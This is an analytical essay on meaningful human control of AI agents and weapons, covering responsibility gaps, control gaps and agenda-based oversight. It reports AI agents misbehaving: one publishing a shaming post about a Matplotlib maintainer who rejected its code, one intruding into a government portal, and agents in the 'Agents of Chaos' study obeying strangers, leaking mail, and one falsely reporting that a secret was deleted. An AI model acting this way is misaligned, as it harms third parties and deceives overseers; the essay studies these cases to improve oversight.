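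A company could satisfy the ordering by making nobody responsible for anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues guard against this by holding that people who exert more control should bear more responsibility. They add that only humans can be responsible, so any authority an AI system has must trace back to a person.

The property about links works in both directions. Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if an AI system carries it out, and investigators can later start from an outcome and readily identify the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition, because people have to log their decisions. They regard all four properties as necessary, but a system could have all four and still not be fully under meaningful human control.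 Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

### Whose reasons count, and which kind?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the relevant reasons must be human ones, whether they belong to a driver, a programmer or a legislature. For example, a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if its passenger is in a hurry. But whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people could agree on everything a system did and still disagree about whether it was under meaningful control. The commander's unlawful weapon is under control if the relevant reasons are hers, but not if they are those of the people who wrote the laws of war. It would be clearer always to say whose control a system is under, as Veluwenkamp does in his definition.

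He also thinks writers on the subject have focused on the wrong kind of reason. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Engineers and philosophers who apply the tracking condition often define reasons as intentions or plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

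Veluwenkamp's objection draws on the theory of guidance control. A drug addict has motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but lacks control because they can't act on the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have it. Veluwenkamp therefore concludes that a system under meaningful control must respond to normative reasons.

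Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambler who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. This is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. If he told it to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, it should refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that an adult's right to decide where to go is itself a normative reason for the car to obey, and that the gambler has no such right over his neighbour's flowers. This seems to deal with both cases, but the designers would then need a theory of what people are entitled to decide for themselves, which the tracking condition doesn't supply.

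Normative reasons cause another difficulty if we use tracking to identify who is responsible. Some reasons belong to particular people. If a woman is my mother, for example, I have a reason to visit her that other people don't have. But classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are the same for everyone. If they are right, a fact that gives a car's operator a reason to brake gives its designer the same reason, so we can't work out who is in control by asking whose reasons the car tracks.

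Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account can reject moral theories of this kind, but many people accept one. They can return to motivating reasons, but then they lose the support of the theory of guidance control. Or they can let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only as a standard for how the system should behave. He prefers the last option, which also handles the case of the unlawful weapon more naturally. The weapon fails the tracking condition because there were decisive reasons against the attack, but the commander is still responsible through tracing.

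### When reasons do not settle the choice

The tracking condition is harder to apply when the reasons don't favour one option. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and thinks it is common, even when people have all the relevant information.

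A designer might try to solve the problem by giving each reason a number, so that the system could always calculate an answer. This is one way to read Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale. But Kozlovski argues that the numbers would often be artificial. For example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and these have no common unit.

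Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose an AI system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and cites the first patient's age. If several other factors favoured the second patient, the doctor can't justify the decision to that patient by citing age alone. The doctor would need to know which trade-offs the designers had built into the system.

Kozlovski mentions several possible responses. Designers could choose one precise meaning for a vague standard, but the choice would be arbitrary. A person could commit to one of the options and so create a new reason for it, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests people do when they choose a career. Or the system could decline to make a recommendation, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common.

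The damage to the tracking condition seems smaller than Kozlovski suggests. His version requires a system to weigh all the reasons and act on the result, but the original counterfactual test doesn't need a single best answer. A system could pick either of two acceptable options and still pass, as long as it would have dropped that option given a strong reason against it. It still matters who chooses, because a system that silently picks one makes a decision that the reasons didn't settle and that was left to a person.

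### The Matplotlib agent

In 2026 an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Shambaugh had rejected code the agent submitted. The agent then researched him and published a post on its blog that portrayed a routine review as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. Its owner later contacted him anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

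Whether the agent was tracking its owner's reasons depends on what the owner had asked for. If the owner didn't want anyone attacked and the agent attacked anyway, it wasn't tracking the owner's reasons. But an owner who exercised little oversight could still have given the agent instructions earlier. If the owner had told the agent to fight every rejection by any means, the attack would have tracked the owner's reasons, much as the unlawful weapon tracked the commander's.

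Shambaugh's reasons were relevant too, because deciding which code to accept was part of his role. The agent's behaviour did depend on his decision, since it presumably wouldn't have attacked him if he had accepted the code. But it should have responded to whether the rejection was fair, and to the fact that publishing a personal attack is a bad way to contest even an unfair one. It doesn't seem to have responded to either. One incident can't fully establish what the agent would have done in other circumstances, but somebody could test this by running it again with different rejections and instructions. An owner who has never run such tests can't claim to have shown that the agent tracks the right reasons.

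Whether the tracing condition was met depends on how strictly we read it. The people who built the model and OpenClaw, the platform the agent ran on, presumably knew in general what such agents can do, but may have thought that each agent's conduct was its owner's responsibility. The owner knew the agent was theirs but may not have expected it to attack a reviewer. Truthdig says that OpenClaw's users often don't understand the implications of what they are running. If no one had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, tracing failed, as it did with the programmers and the commanders.

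But someone who didn't understand the danger and only could have done so also meets the condition. Anyone who lets an agent run a blog with little supervision could foresee that it might publish something nasty, so on this reading the owner probably met the condition. The stricter reading fits the purpose of tracing better, because an owner who could have thought about the danger but didn't would not have acted to prevent it.

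The owner's anonymity causes a separate problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a suitable person exist, but Shambaugh might never have heard from that person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' backward link would fail, because nobody could readily trace the post back to the decisions behind it. A bioethicist writing in Truthdig favours a publicly named owner for every agent and an "authority envelope" that specifies what the agent may do, to whom, and when it must stop and ask.

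For this agent, the envelope might have allowed it to submit code and reply to reviewers, but not to publish anything about a named person. The owner could then have had some control over the agent even while asleep. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions would have helped only if the agent followed them, so withholding the blog password would have been safer.

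## Does human control justify holding people responsible?

People who call for meaningful human control often give responsibility as their reason. If somebody controls a weapon or an AI agent, they argue, there will be somebody to hold responsible when it causes harm. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a system did only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what it might do.
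2. When a system is under meaningful human control, at least one identifiable person has this control and knowledge.
3. If laws or company rules require meaningful human control, the systems they cover will be under it.
4. So if we require meaningful human control, there will always be someone we can fairly blame when a system causes harm.

The claim about fair blame is moral, so no experiment could settle it. The claim that requiring control produces control is empirical, and it is often false. For example, Uber required its backup driver in Tempe to watch the road, but she didn't keep her attention on it. Premise 2 is partly a matter of definition. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system is under meaningful human control only if someone can understand both the system and their responsibility for it. But whether a particular company has such a person is an empirical question.

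Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because control and knowledge are necessary for fair blame but not sufficient. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give the example of someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move because their own mother needs urgent care. This person knows what they are doing and controls it completely, but does nothing wrong. Similarly, a deployer might control an agent well and take every sensible precaution, yet the agent might still harm somebody. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that someone won't be able to say "I had no control" or "I couldn't have known". We can then judge that person's conduct fairly, and we may find that they weren't at fault.

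The argument also depends on how much control responsibility requires. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, borrows a distinction between a strong conception, on which control must be full and direct, and a weak one, on which it can be partial or indirect. He thinks Matthias found a responsibility gap only by assuming the strong conception, and that weak control is enough for blame.

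Defenders of the argument therefore face a dilemma. If blame requires full and direct control, a supervisor who can only interrupt an agent doesn't have enough. If indirect control is enough, whoever decided to run the agent usually has it already, without any new requirement. The requirement could still help by ensuring that this person understands the risks, which is the knowledge half of the first premise.

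"Control" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) cites the philosopher Scott Robbins for the point that each word in "meaningful human control" needs unpacking. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, wants humans to control individual attacks and not just overall operations. The US Department of Defense refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and asks, among other things, that trained operators can readily understand a weapon and have clear procedures for switching it off. An anti-missile system that fires without human approval fails the Human Rights Watch standard but could meet the Department of Defense's. If a government defended a law using one meaning and then wrote the other into it, it would not have shown that the law makes blame fair.

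### What follows from the argument, and what doesn't

The argument does give a good reason to design and staff systems so that people have control. If a company wants an employee to answer for the payments its agent makes, then before anything goes wrong it should show her what each payment is for, give her time to check it, and let her refuse it without getting into trouble.

After something goes wrong, people sometimes reason that a person is responsible because they were in the loop. Wood describes soldiers and analysts who act on targets that AI software recommends. A human approves every strike, but the software's recommendation comes first and frames everything they consider afterwards. People also often trust such software more than their own judgment. Wood thinks that people who just defer to it aren't meaningfully controlling anything. Blaming them for the whole result would put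 them in a moral crumple zone. They could still be at fault for not doing something they were able to do, such as questioning a target when they had time to check it.

People also make the reverse mistake of assuming that someone must be responsible for a harm and inferring that someone had control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks criticise similar reasoning about organisations by the philosopher David Copp. He imagines a corporate wrong for which every member has an excuse or a justification. Because he finds it implausible that nothing and nobody is to blame, he concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if an organisation can't respond to moral reasons, our wish to blame it doesn't give it that ability. Similarly, our wish to blame an overseer doesn't mean that the overseer could have stopped the AI agent.

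Comparisons with humans can encourage this mistake. Sparrow imagined a weapon's action and pointed out that prosecutors would immediately charge a human soldier with a war crime for doing the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and we don't blame young children.

Harm can still be evidence of fault. When a new building collapses, it's reasonable to suspect that somebody was careless, but investigators have to find out whether anyone was. In the Medicare case, the best evidence would be OpenAI's records of how it chose the agent's safeguards and monitoring, since the intrusion alone doesn't show what anyone there could have foreseen.

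### Which responsibility needs which control?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI threatens three kinds of responsibility besides blame, and that meaningful human control can help with all four. But the four kinds don't all need the same control.

| Kind of responsibility | How a gap can arise | Control or knowledge it needs |
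|---|---|---|
| Culpability: blameworthiness for wrongdoing | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Control over the act or over an earlier choice that led to it, and knowledge of the danger |
| Moral accountability: a duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | An understanding of the system and of one's own part in the decision |
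| Public accountability: a public official's duty to explain their actions to a public forum | A government agency relies on a private company's software and can't explain its decisions | Access to records, and authority over the people who build and run the software |
| Active responsibility: a duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits of AI | Power to change the design, limits or staffing, and the will to use it |

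Culpability requires more control than other kinds of responsibility, but people can exercise that control before the harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same applies to a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure that the technology's developers are to blame, as they have less say in such decisions.

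A commander can be to blame even if he can't explain why a weapon chose its target, so a lack of explainability isn't necessarily an excuse. Explainability isn't enough for blame either, because a few experts may be able to reconstruct months later what a complex system did even if nobody could have predicted it.

Public accountability can fail for reasons that have little to do with how an AI model works. With decision software, programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies, now have much of the discretion over individual cases that frontline officials used to have. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain mistakes made by the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Letting an official stop the software would not have produced an explanation, so the agencies needed contracts that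 required the companies to provide one.

People can also have plenty of control and still lack active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy isn't her job. She can change the products but sees no obligation to. They also describe soldiers who know the law well but haven't had enough training, or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

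Khomkhunsorn thinks these other gaps are more urgent than the one in culpability. He particularly worries that people who rely on AI may stop experiencing its results as their own, and he quotes a description of this distance as a "moral buffer". Such distance would hinder prevention even if philosophers proved that somebody is always to blame, because people who don't feel responsible for a system are less likely to check it.

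### Answering without control over the act

Relational views raise a more basic difficulty for the argument from control. If Kiener's lorry driver owes the family an answer for an accident he couldn't avoid, then people sometimes have to answer for harms they couldn't control at the time. A government therefore can't defend meaningful human control by saying that without it, nobody would have to answer for what AI agents do. It could still argue that without control there might be nobody to blame, and that more people would get hurt.

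To be held responsible, a person still needs some control over the general danger, though not over the particular act, because only someone who can take precautions can have a duty to take them.

Control also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the harm an agent causes. The owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have directed every word of its post and still remained anonymous. The people harmed will have somebody to question only if the law separately requires it, for example by making owners identify themselves.

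Even if people can answer for an agent without controlling it, a company has reason not to neglect control and prepare good explanations instead, because an honest explanation has to include the precautions it took. "We had no way of stopping it" is an answer, but it leads to blame if the company could have built a way.

### Are responsibility gaps a problem?

The argument from control also assumes that it would be bad if nobody were to blame. The philosopher Peter Königs doubts this. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, reports that Königs challenges anyone worried about responsibility gaps to explain why a machine's autonomy would create a gap and why the gap would be bad. Königs accepts that gaps may sometimes arise but writes that "we need not be too concerned about them".

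Königs disputes the worry that people who can't be blamed will take less care. He argues that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is clearly to blame, however autonomous the machine was. A responsibility gap arises only when nobody behaved badly, so there was no bad behaviour for blame to discourage.

Champagne responds that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is, so anyone who says that gaps exist but don't matter has misunderstood the word. Königs anticipated this argument, and says that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he will deny that there are any. That seems a fair reply, since changing the definition doesn't show that a blameless accident has wronged anyone.

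Champagne also argues that Königs underestimates autonomy. He compares an autonomous robot to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide where to go. He asks whether we would be justified in holding the police officer who fired a bullet responsible if the bullet chose its own target. That would depend on what the officer knew.

 

An officer who knew that the bullets aimed themselves would be reckless to fire them in a crowded street. Champagne himself suggests that society should either refuse to release such robots or hold whoever releases them responsible for the results. Both suggestions rely on the fact that humans control whether the robots are released.

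Engineers have long accepted that some harms are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's point that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same is acceptable for AI if the risk is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object to letting experts set the standard. Engineers may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect, while the public reasonably expects more. Courts have recognized this problem in medical negligence cases, and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice.

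Königs's defence is weakest when nobody can find out who was careless. Blame deters people only if they expect others to discover what they did, and with an AI agent the evidence may be spread over several companies. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by the names, the first means not knowing who is responsible, and the second means that the wrong people have control, or nobody does. Better records would help with the first problem but wouldn't give anyone the ability to stop an agent.

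### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further than Königs and argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. They define one as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

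This argument works against their definition, but not against a more modest one, on which a responsibility gap is a case where harm occurs and no one meets the usual conditions for responsibility. The modest definition involves no contradiction because it doesn't imply that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call such a case an accident.

Their positive proposal doesn't depend on this dispute. They think the real danger is a control gap, in which an agent's actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he gets into the car, even if he reaches home without hitting anyone, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes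 has no control gap.

With machines, the duty to close control gaps falls on the people Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. They can do this through meaningful human control, which lets operators understand a machine and step in. They could also give the machine moral agency, if that ever becomes possible, or reduce the risk so that the machine needs less control. For instance, they can set a hard limit on how much money software may risk, and regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas.

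This gives a better reason for requiring control than the need for someone to blame. OpenAI's agent arguably had a control gap before it approached the Medicare portal. A regulator that knew this could have told OpenAI to close the gap without waiting for an intrusion or looking for a culprit. OpenAI might have done so by cutting off the agent's internet access, without adding a supervisor.

The concept of a control gap leaves some difficulties unresolved. Someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's objection to leaving this to experts applies here too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by its enablers, who are in principle to blame for it. This comes close to inferring fault from harm, which they warn against. A defect that nobody could have known about might make a machine an unacceptable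 risk even though its designers did nothing wrong. Their "in principle" leaves room for such an excuse, but investigators would have to check for one.

### Setting limits beforehand

Like Roorda, Wood argues that commanders can keep control of a weapon, and responsibility for it, without approving each attack. He considers weapons that select and attack targets when nobody can guide or stop them, and works out what limits people can set beforehand.

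Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are out but farmers almost certainly aren't. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, and give it a list of markings that identify things it must never attack. The hardware also limits what the weapon can attack, since one with a range of five miles can't hit a city fifty miles away. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

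The commander knew that the weapon could still hit a bulldozer and chose to accept that risk. Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier can't control where the fragments go but is responsible for throwing the grenade. So premise 1 of the argument from control doesn't support a demand for live supervision, although supervision might prevent some mistakes.

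Wood also uses a thermostat to criticise the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, and the thermostat's owner forgets to turn up the heat. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood says it is still under the owner's control, and the owner has simply been forgetful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already allowed for something like this by applying the condition to people and machines together, so the humans can be the ones who respond. On their version, the owner and the thermostat together should have responded to the colleague's needs, and they didn't.

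Wood's idea of control is sometimes too loose. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control in a grossly negligent way. This is enough to blame the shooter, but it does not protect people nearby. Only the stricter standard Wood gives elsewhere would do much to prevent harm. It requires the people who deploy a system to know it well enough to foresee its results and limit their range.

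The argument also depends on the limits holding. Wood assumes that the people deploying a weapon act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. His clearest limits are physical, such as a weapon's range, which it can't exceed. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code has many more ways to reach a goal, so telling it not to use an account is a much weaker limit than withholding the password.

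## Can people control agents that work for hours or direct other agents?

An AI agent that manages a professor's email may handle dozens of messages an hour. It drafts routine replies, books meetings, declines requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. This is the secretary agent that Baum and colleagues imagine, which kept refusing a student's requests for supervision. The professor wants to control what the agent does in her name without doing its work herself.

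### Approving each action or reviewing the totals

She could approve every message before it goes out. But if the agent handles 40 an hour and she needs a minute for each, approvals would take two-thirds of her working time, and she might as well answer many of the emails herself.

She could read faster, but then she would miss things. Markus Langer, one of Baum's co-authors, has analysed oversight as a problem of signal detection, in which an overseer tries to pick out a few bad outputs among many good ones. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that the professor catches 90% of them, which is very good, but also wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. She will stop about 54 messages, about 50 of them harmless. After a few days of this she will probably start approving messages without much thought.

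In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a usually reliable computer did worse at monitoring a simulated flight than people without one. The computer monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The professor has a harder job, because no reliable instrument shows her whether an email was a good idea. Baum and colleagues treat it as an open question when overseers lose vigilance as an agent's output grows.

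The professor could instead read a summary at the end of each month, but it might hide a harmful pattern or reveal it too late. In the example, the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that was already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, while journalists and collaborators get their meetings. A total of declined meetings wouldn't reveal this. A more detailed summary might, but by then students would have lost a month of supervision. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six people who each had a plausible reason to see it, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than the professor would have allowed.

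### Writing the agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that the professor oversee the agent mostly before and after it works. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account, in which the supervisor of an automated system plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and the more a machine does by itself, the less of its work anyone can watch. So the supervisor should put more effort into planning, teaching and learning.

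Good managers already work like this with their staff. They set goals and limits, leave people to get on with the job and look at the results. But a human secretary picks up a lot that nobody tells her, for example that the professor always makes time for students. An AI agent hasn't spent years in the department, and correcting it in conversation may not change how it behaves next week. The professor therefore has to write down much of what a colleague would simply know. Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content:

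- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue, and what comes first when purposes conflict. The professor might want quick replies to everyone, but put supervision ahead of interviews.
- **Permissions** set out what the agent may do and with which data. It may decline meetings, for instance, but may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations** are the values and commitments that should guide it when no rule settles the matter, such as her commitment to mentoring. These are mostly distal reasons, the more general kind that a single action rarely brings to mind.
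- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions under which it must stop and ask. One might be a second refusal to the same student in a month.

The triggers mean that the professor still approves some actions, but she has chosen in advance which ones deserve her attention.

She doesn't have to invent the whole agenda, because much of it comes from her roles. As an employee she has to follow the university's confidentiality rules, and as a supervisor she has to make time for her students. Roles can also conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, and the agenda then needs some guidance on which matters more.

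Baum and colleagues also use roles to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that reasons shared by everyone can't show who is in control. They reply that even if everyone has a reason to want students taught well, this reason is in the agenda because the professor supervises these students. This is a good answer for people with well-defined jobs, but it is less helpful for someone who runs an agent as a hobby. Baum and colleagues accept that their account covers only principals whose roles give them such reasons.

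An agenda can't list every exception to its rules. For example, an agent might have permission to decline unsolicited media requests, then receive one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The agent therefore needs to know why a rule exists so that it can recognise when the rule doesn't apply.

Developers also have to make the agent follow the agenda. They can train a model to respond to the right reasons, build limits into the agent's decision process, or put limits around it, such as a network that blocks certain connections. Baum and colleagues expect a working system to combine all three. With the confidentiality rule, for example, training might teach the agent to recognise a confidential manuscript in an unfamiliar form, but only an outside limit, such as keeping manuscripts in a folder the agent can't open, will work when the training fails.

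### Running, inspecting and revising

The professor's first agenda will contain mistakes, so Baum and colleagues describe a cycle for revising it. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and perhaps tests it on simulated emails. The agent then runs. In the inspection phase, she examines what it did over many messages, using comments from people it affected and software that helps her find patterns. She then revises the agenda and starts again. Parts of the cycle can take minutes, as when the agent flags a message for her, while others may wait until her job changes.

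In the secretary example, the professor looks back over a week and sees that most of the refusals went to students. She had never written that supervision comes first because it seemed too obvious, and she notices the omission only when she sees its effects. Inspection can also reveal choices that the agenda left open, such as whether a collaborator in a hurry outranks a student who has waited a fortnight. The student may object to the professor's decision, and that objection is also part of the inspection.

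This is a sensible way to learn from small mistakes, but somebody has to suffer the first one. A student who loses a week of supervision can get it back. OpenAI couldn't have used this method to learn that its research agent might break into a government portal, because the first mistake would already have been an intrusion. Simulated runs and firm outside limits have to be the main protection against harms of that kind, with inspection afterwards only as a backup.

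The cycle makes three demands on the technology:

1. **Articulability.** The system must be able to hold reasons, with their exceptions and relative importance. If it reduces "protect students' time" to "never decline a student", it has lost the point of the instruction.
2. **Inspectability.** The professor must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. A million explanations that no human has time to read would fail this demand even if every one of them were accurate.
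3. **Modifiability.** Her corrections must reach the agent reliably and soon. If each one had to wait for the developer to retrain the model, she would be inspecting the results of an agenda she had already abandoned.

Baum and colleagues mention one experimental design meant to achieve this. One module uses reasons to work out which types of action are permissible, a second chooses the most useful of those, and a guard enforces the limits while the agent runs. But they think the evidence suggests that agents now in use don't properly meet the three demands. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't have it yet, companies should wait to deploy them.

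### Who answers for which failure?

Suppose the agent has sent a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures that could explain it.

| Failure | What might have happened | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The professor never wrote that manuscripts are confidential | The professor |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the system lost the exception she included, or her correction never reached the agent | The developer |
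| Compliance | The agent had the instruction in usable form and sent the manuscript anyway | The developer |
| Inspection | The agent had been forwarding manuscripts for weeks and nobody noticed | The professor if she didn't look; the developer if the records were unreadable |

More than one of these failures can happen at once. If the professor skipped her inspections and the agent also ignored its instructions, she and the developer each have to answer for the whole harm. There may also have been no failure: the agenda was reasonable, the agent followed it, and the professor checked, but an email still went astray in a way nobody could have expected. Under strict moral answerability, she still owes her collaborator an answer in that case, though she may not be to blame.

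An investigator can check for failures in the order the table lists them. The agenda shows whether there was a specification failure. To tell a translation failure from a compliance failure, the investigator needs to know what the agent actually received, and usually only the developer can find that out. Developers could use this to blame the customer's instructions, so the professor should have her own copy of the records.

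The scheme is too simple because it treats the developer as one party. One company may train the model and another may build the email tool, and each can then blame the other. The professor may also have chosen a product that everyone knew was unreliable, and that choice is her failure even though the agent's disobedience isn't.

Baum and colleagues go further, claiming that writing, monitoring and refining the agenda is all the professor must do, in her role, to guard against the agent's harms. This seems wrong, because if a manuscript has leaked, she should also tell her collaborator at once so the collaborator can stop it from spreading. Even if OpenAI had written an excellent new agenda for its test agents in August, it could still have left Services Australia uninformed for four weeks.

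### Oversight for show

A company could keep a well-written agenda and hold an inspection meeting every month without ever changing anything. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. They admit that their approach can't prevent it, and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to spot, because a genuine agenda contains reasons and a genuine inspection covers patterns over time. The documents might even make matters worse by giving the impression that somebody is in control.

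A regulator could test for meaningful human control by asking when an inspection last led to a change in the agenda, and whether the agent then behaved differently. If nobody can name such a change, either the first agenda was unusually good or the inspections weren't serious.

Oversight can also become a pretense because the overseer has no time for it. Baum and colleagues insist that employers treat this time as a requirement. Employers and funders may also dictate part of the agenda, so a professor could have to defend rules she didn't write and wasn't allowed to change. If the people who wrote the rules don't also have to answer for them, she is in a moral crumple zone.

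### Control through trust

Most of the agenda applies before and after a run, whereas Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, focus more on what happens while a person and a machine work together. They say most researchers studying trust in automation treat the operator as an information processor with limited capacity, and try to show the operator the right information at the right time. They accept that this helps. But in complicated work, people often lack important information even though they have too much to read, and someone tired of making decisions may hand the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

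Chiou and Lee therefore study the pair. They want machines to be responsive, meaning able to anticipate what would be useful in varied situations and provide it. Their five draft criteria are that the machine:

- has the resources for its task, and says so in good time if it doesn't;
- anticipates the person's needs, and notices when the person has missed something;
- makes clear who is doing what;
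- understands its surroundings and notices changes;
- puts shared goals ahead of the person's own goals when they conflict.

By these standards, a good secretary agent would tell the professor on Wednesday that it had just declined a third student, while she could still do something about it, rather than wait for the monthly review. This addresses a weakness in the agenda approach, which relies on the professor having thought of the right trigger.

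The criteria are still untested. Chiou and Lee's team reduced a list of 15 issues to five criteria, then searched the literature and chose 315 of the 2,981 articles they found for full review. They report substantial support for each criterion, but a trial with human participants was still to come. They also don't resolve whose goals an agent should follow under the last criterion, shared goals. Their example is a commander's goals, but in a university it isn't obvious whether the agent should side with the professor or with the dean who wants fewer meetings.

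The professor may also trust a considerate agent that remembers how she likes to work more than its judgement deserves, and she might then inspect its work less. Chiou and Lee call their view relational, but they mean the relation between the operator and the machine, which leaves out the student whose requests the agent declined. An agent could be pleasant to work with and still treat students badly, so the professor would need both a responsive agent and an agenda that protects other people.

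### Whom do agents obey?

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people share oversight, where agents negotiate with one another, and where the principal is an institution. This excludes many cases, including OpenAI's test agents. But even an agent with a single owner deals with other people and must determine whose instructions to follow.

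In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with six agents on OpenClaw, the platform used by the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a separate virtual computer, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

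The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless the request looked obviously harmful, even when it served no purpose of the owner's. Some handed over private correspondence. One agent destroyed its own email setup to protect a non-owner's secret, then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. An owner who read only the agent's reports would have missed this, so inspection has to include the state of the system itself.

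Shapira and colleagues think these agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable picture of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had asked most recently or insistently. This is partly because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it has no sure way to tell which has authority. Writing "obey only me" in the agenda therefore won't be enough.

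The experiment shows what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures and chose eleven cases to illustrate them. They also describe attempts that failed because the agents refused. The agents had very broad access to their computers and none of the tool restrictions that a careful deployer would have added. But they weren't very independent. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. More independent agents would have had more time to act on a stranger's request before anyone noticed.

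Baum and colleagues cite this study as the clearest evidence of compliance failures, for which they hold the developer responsible. That is only partly fair here. The model's developer should explain why it obeys strangers, and OpenClaw's makers should explain why the platform gives it so little help in recognising its owner. But an owner who leaves every permission open has also written a bad agenda. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the destroyed email setup but do not answer. The person who made the request also shares responsibility.

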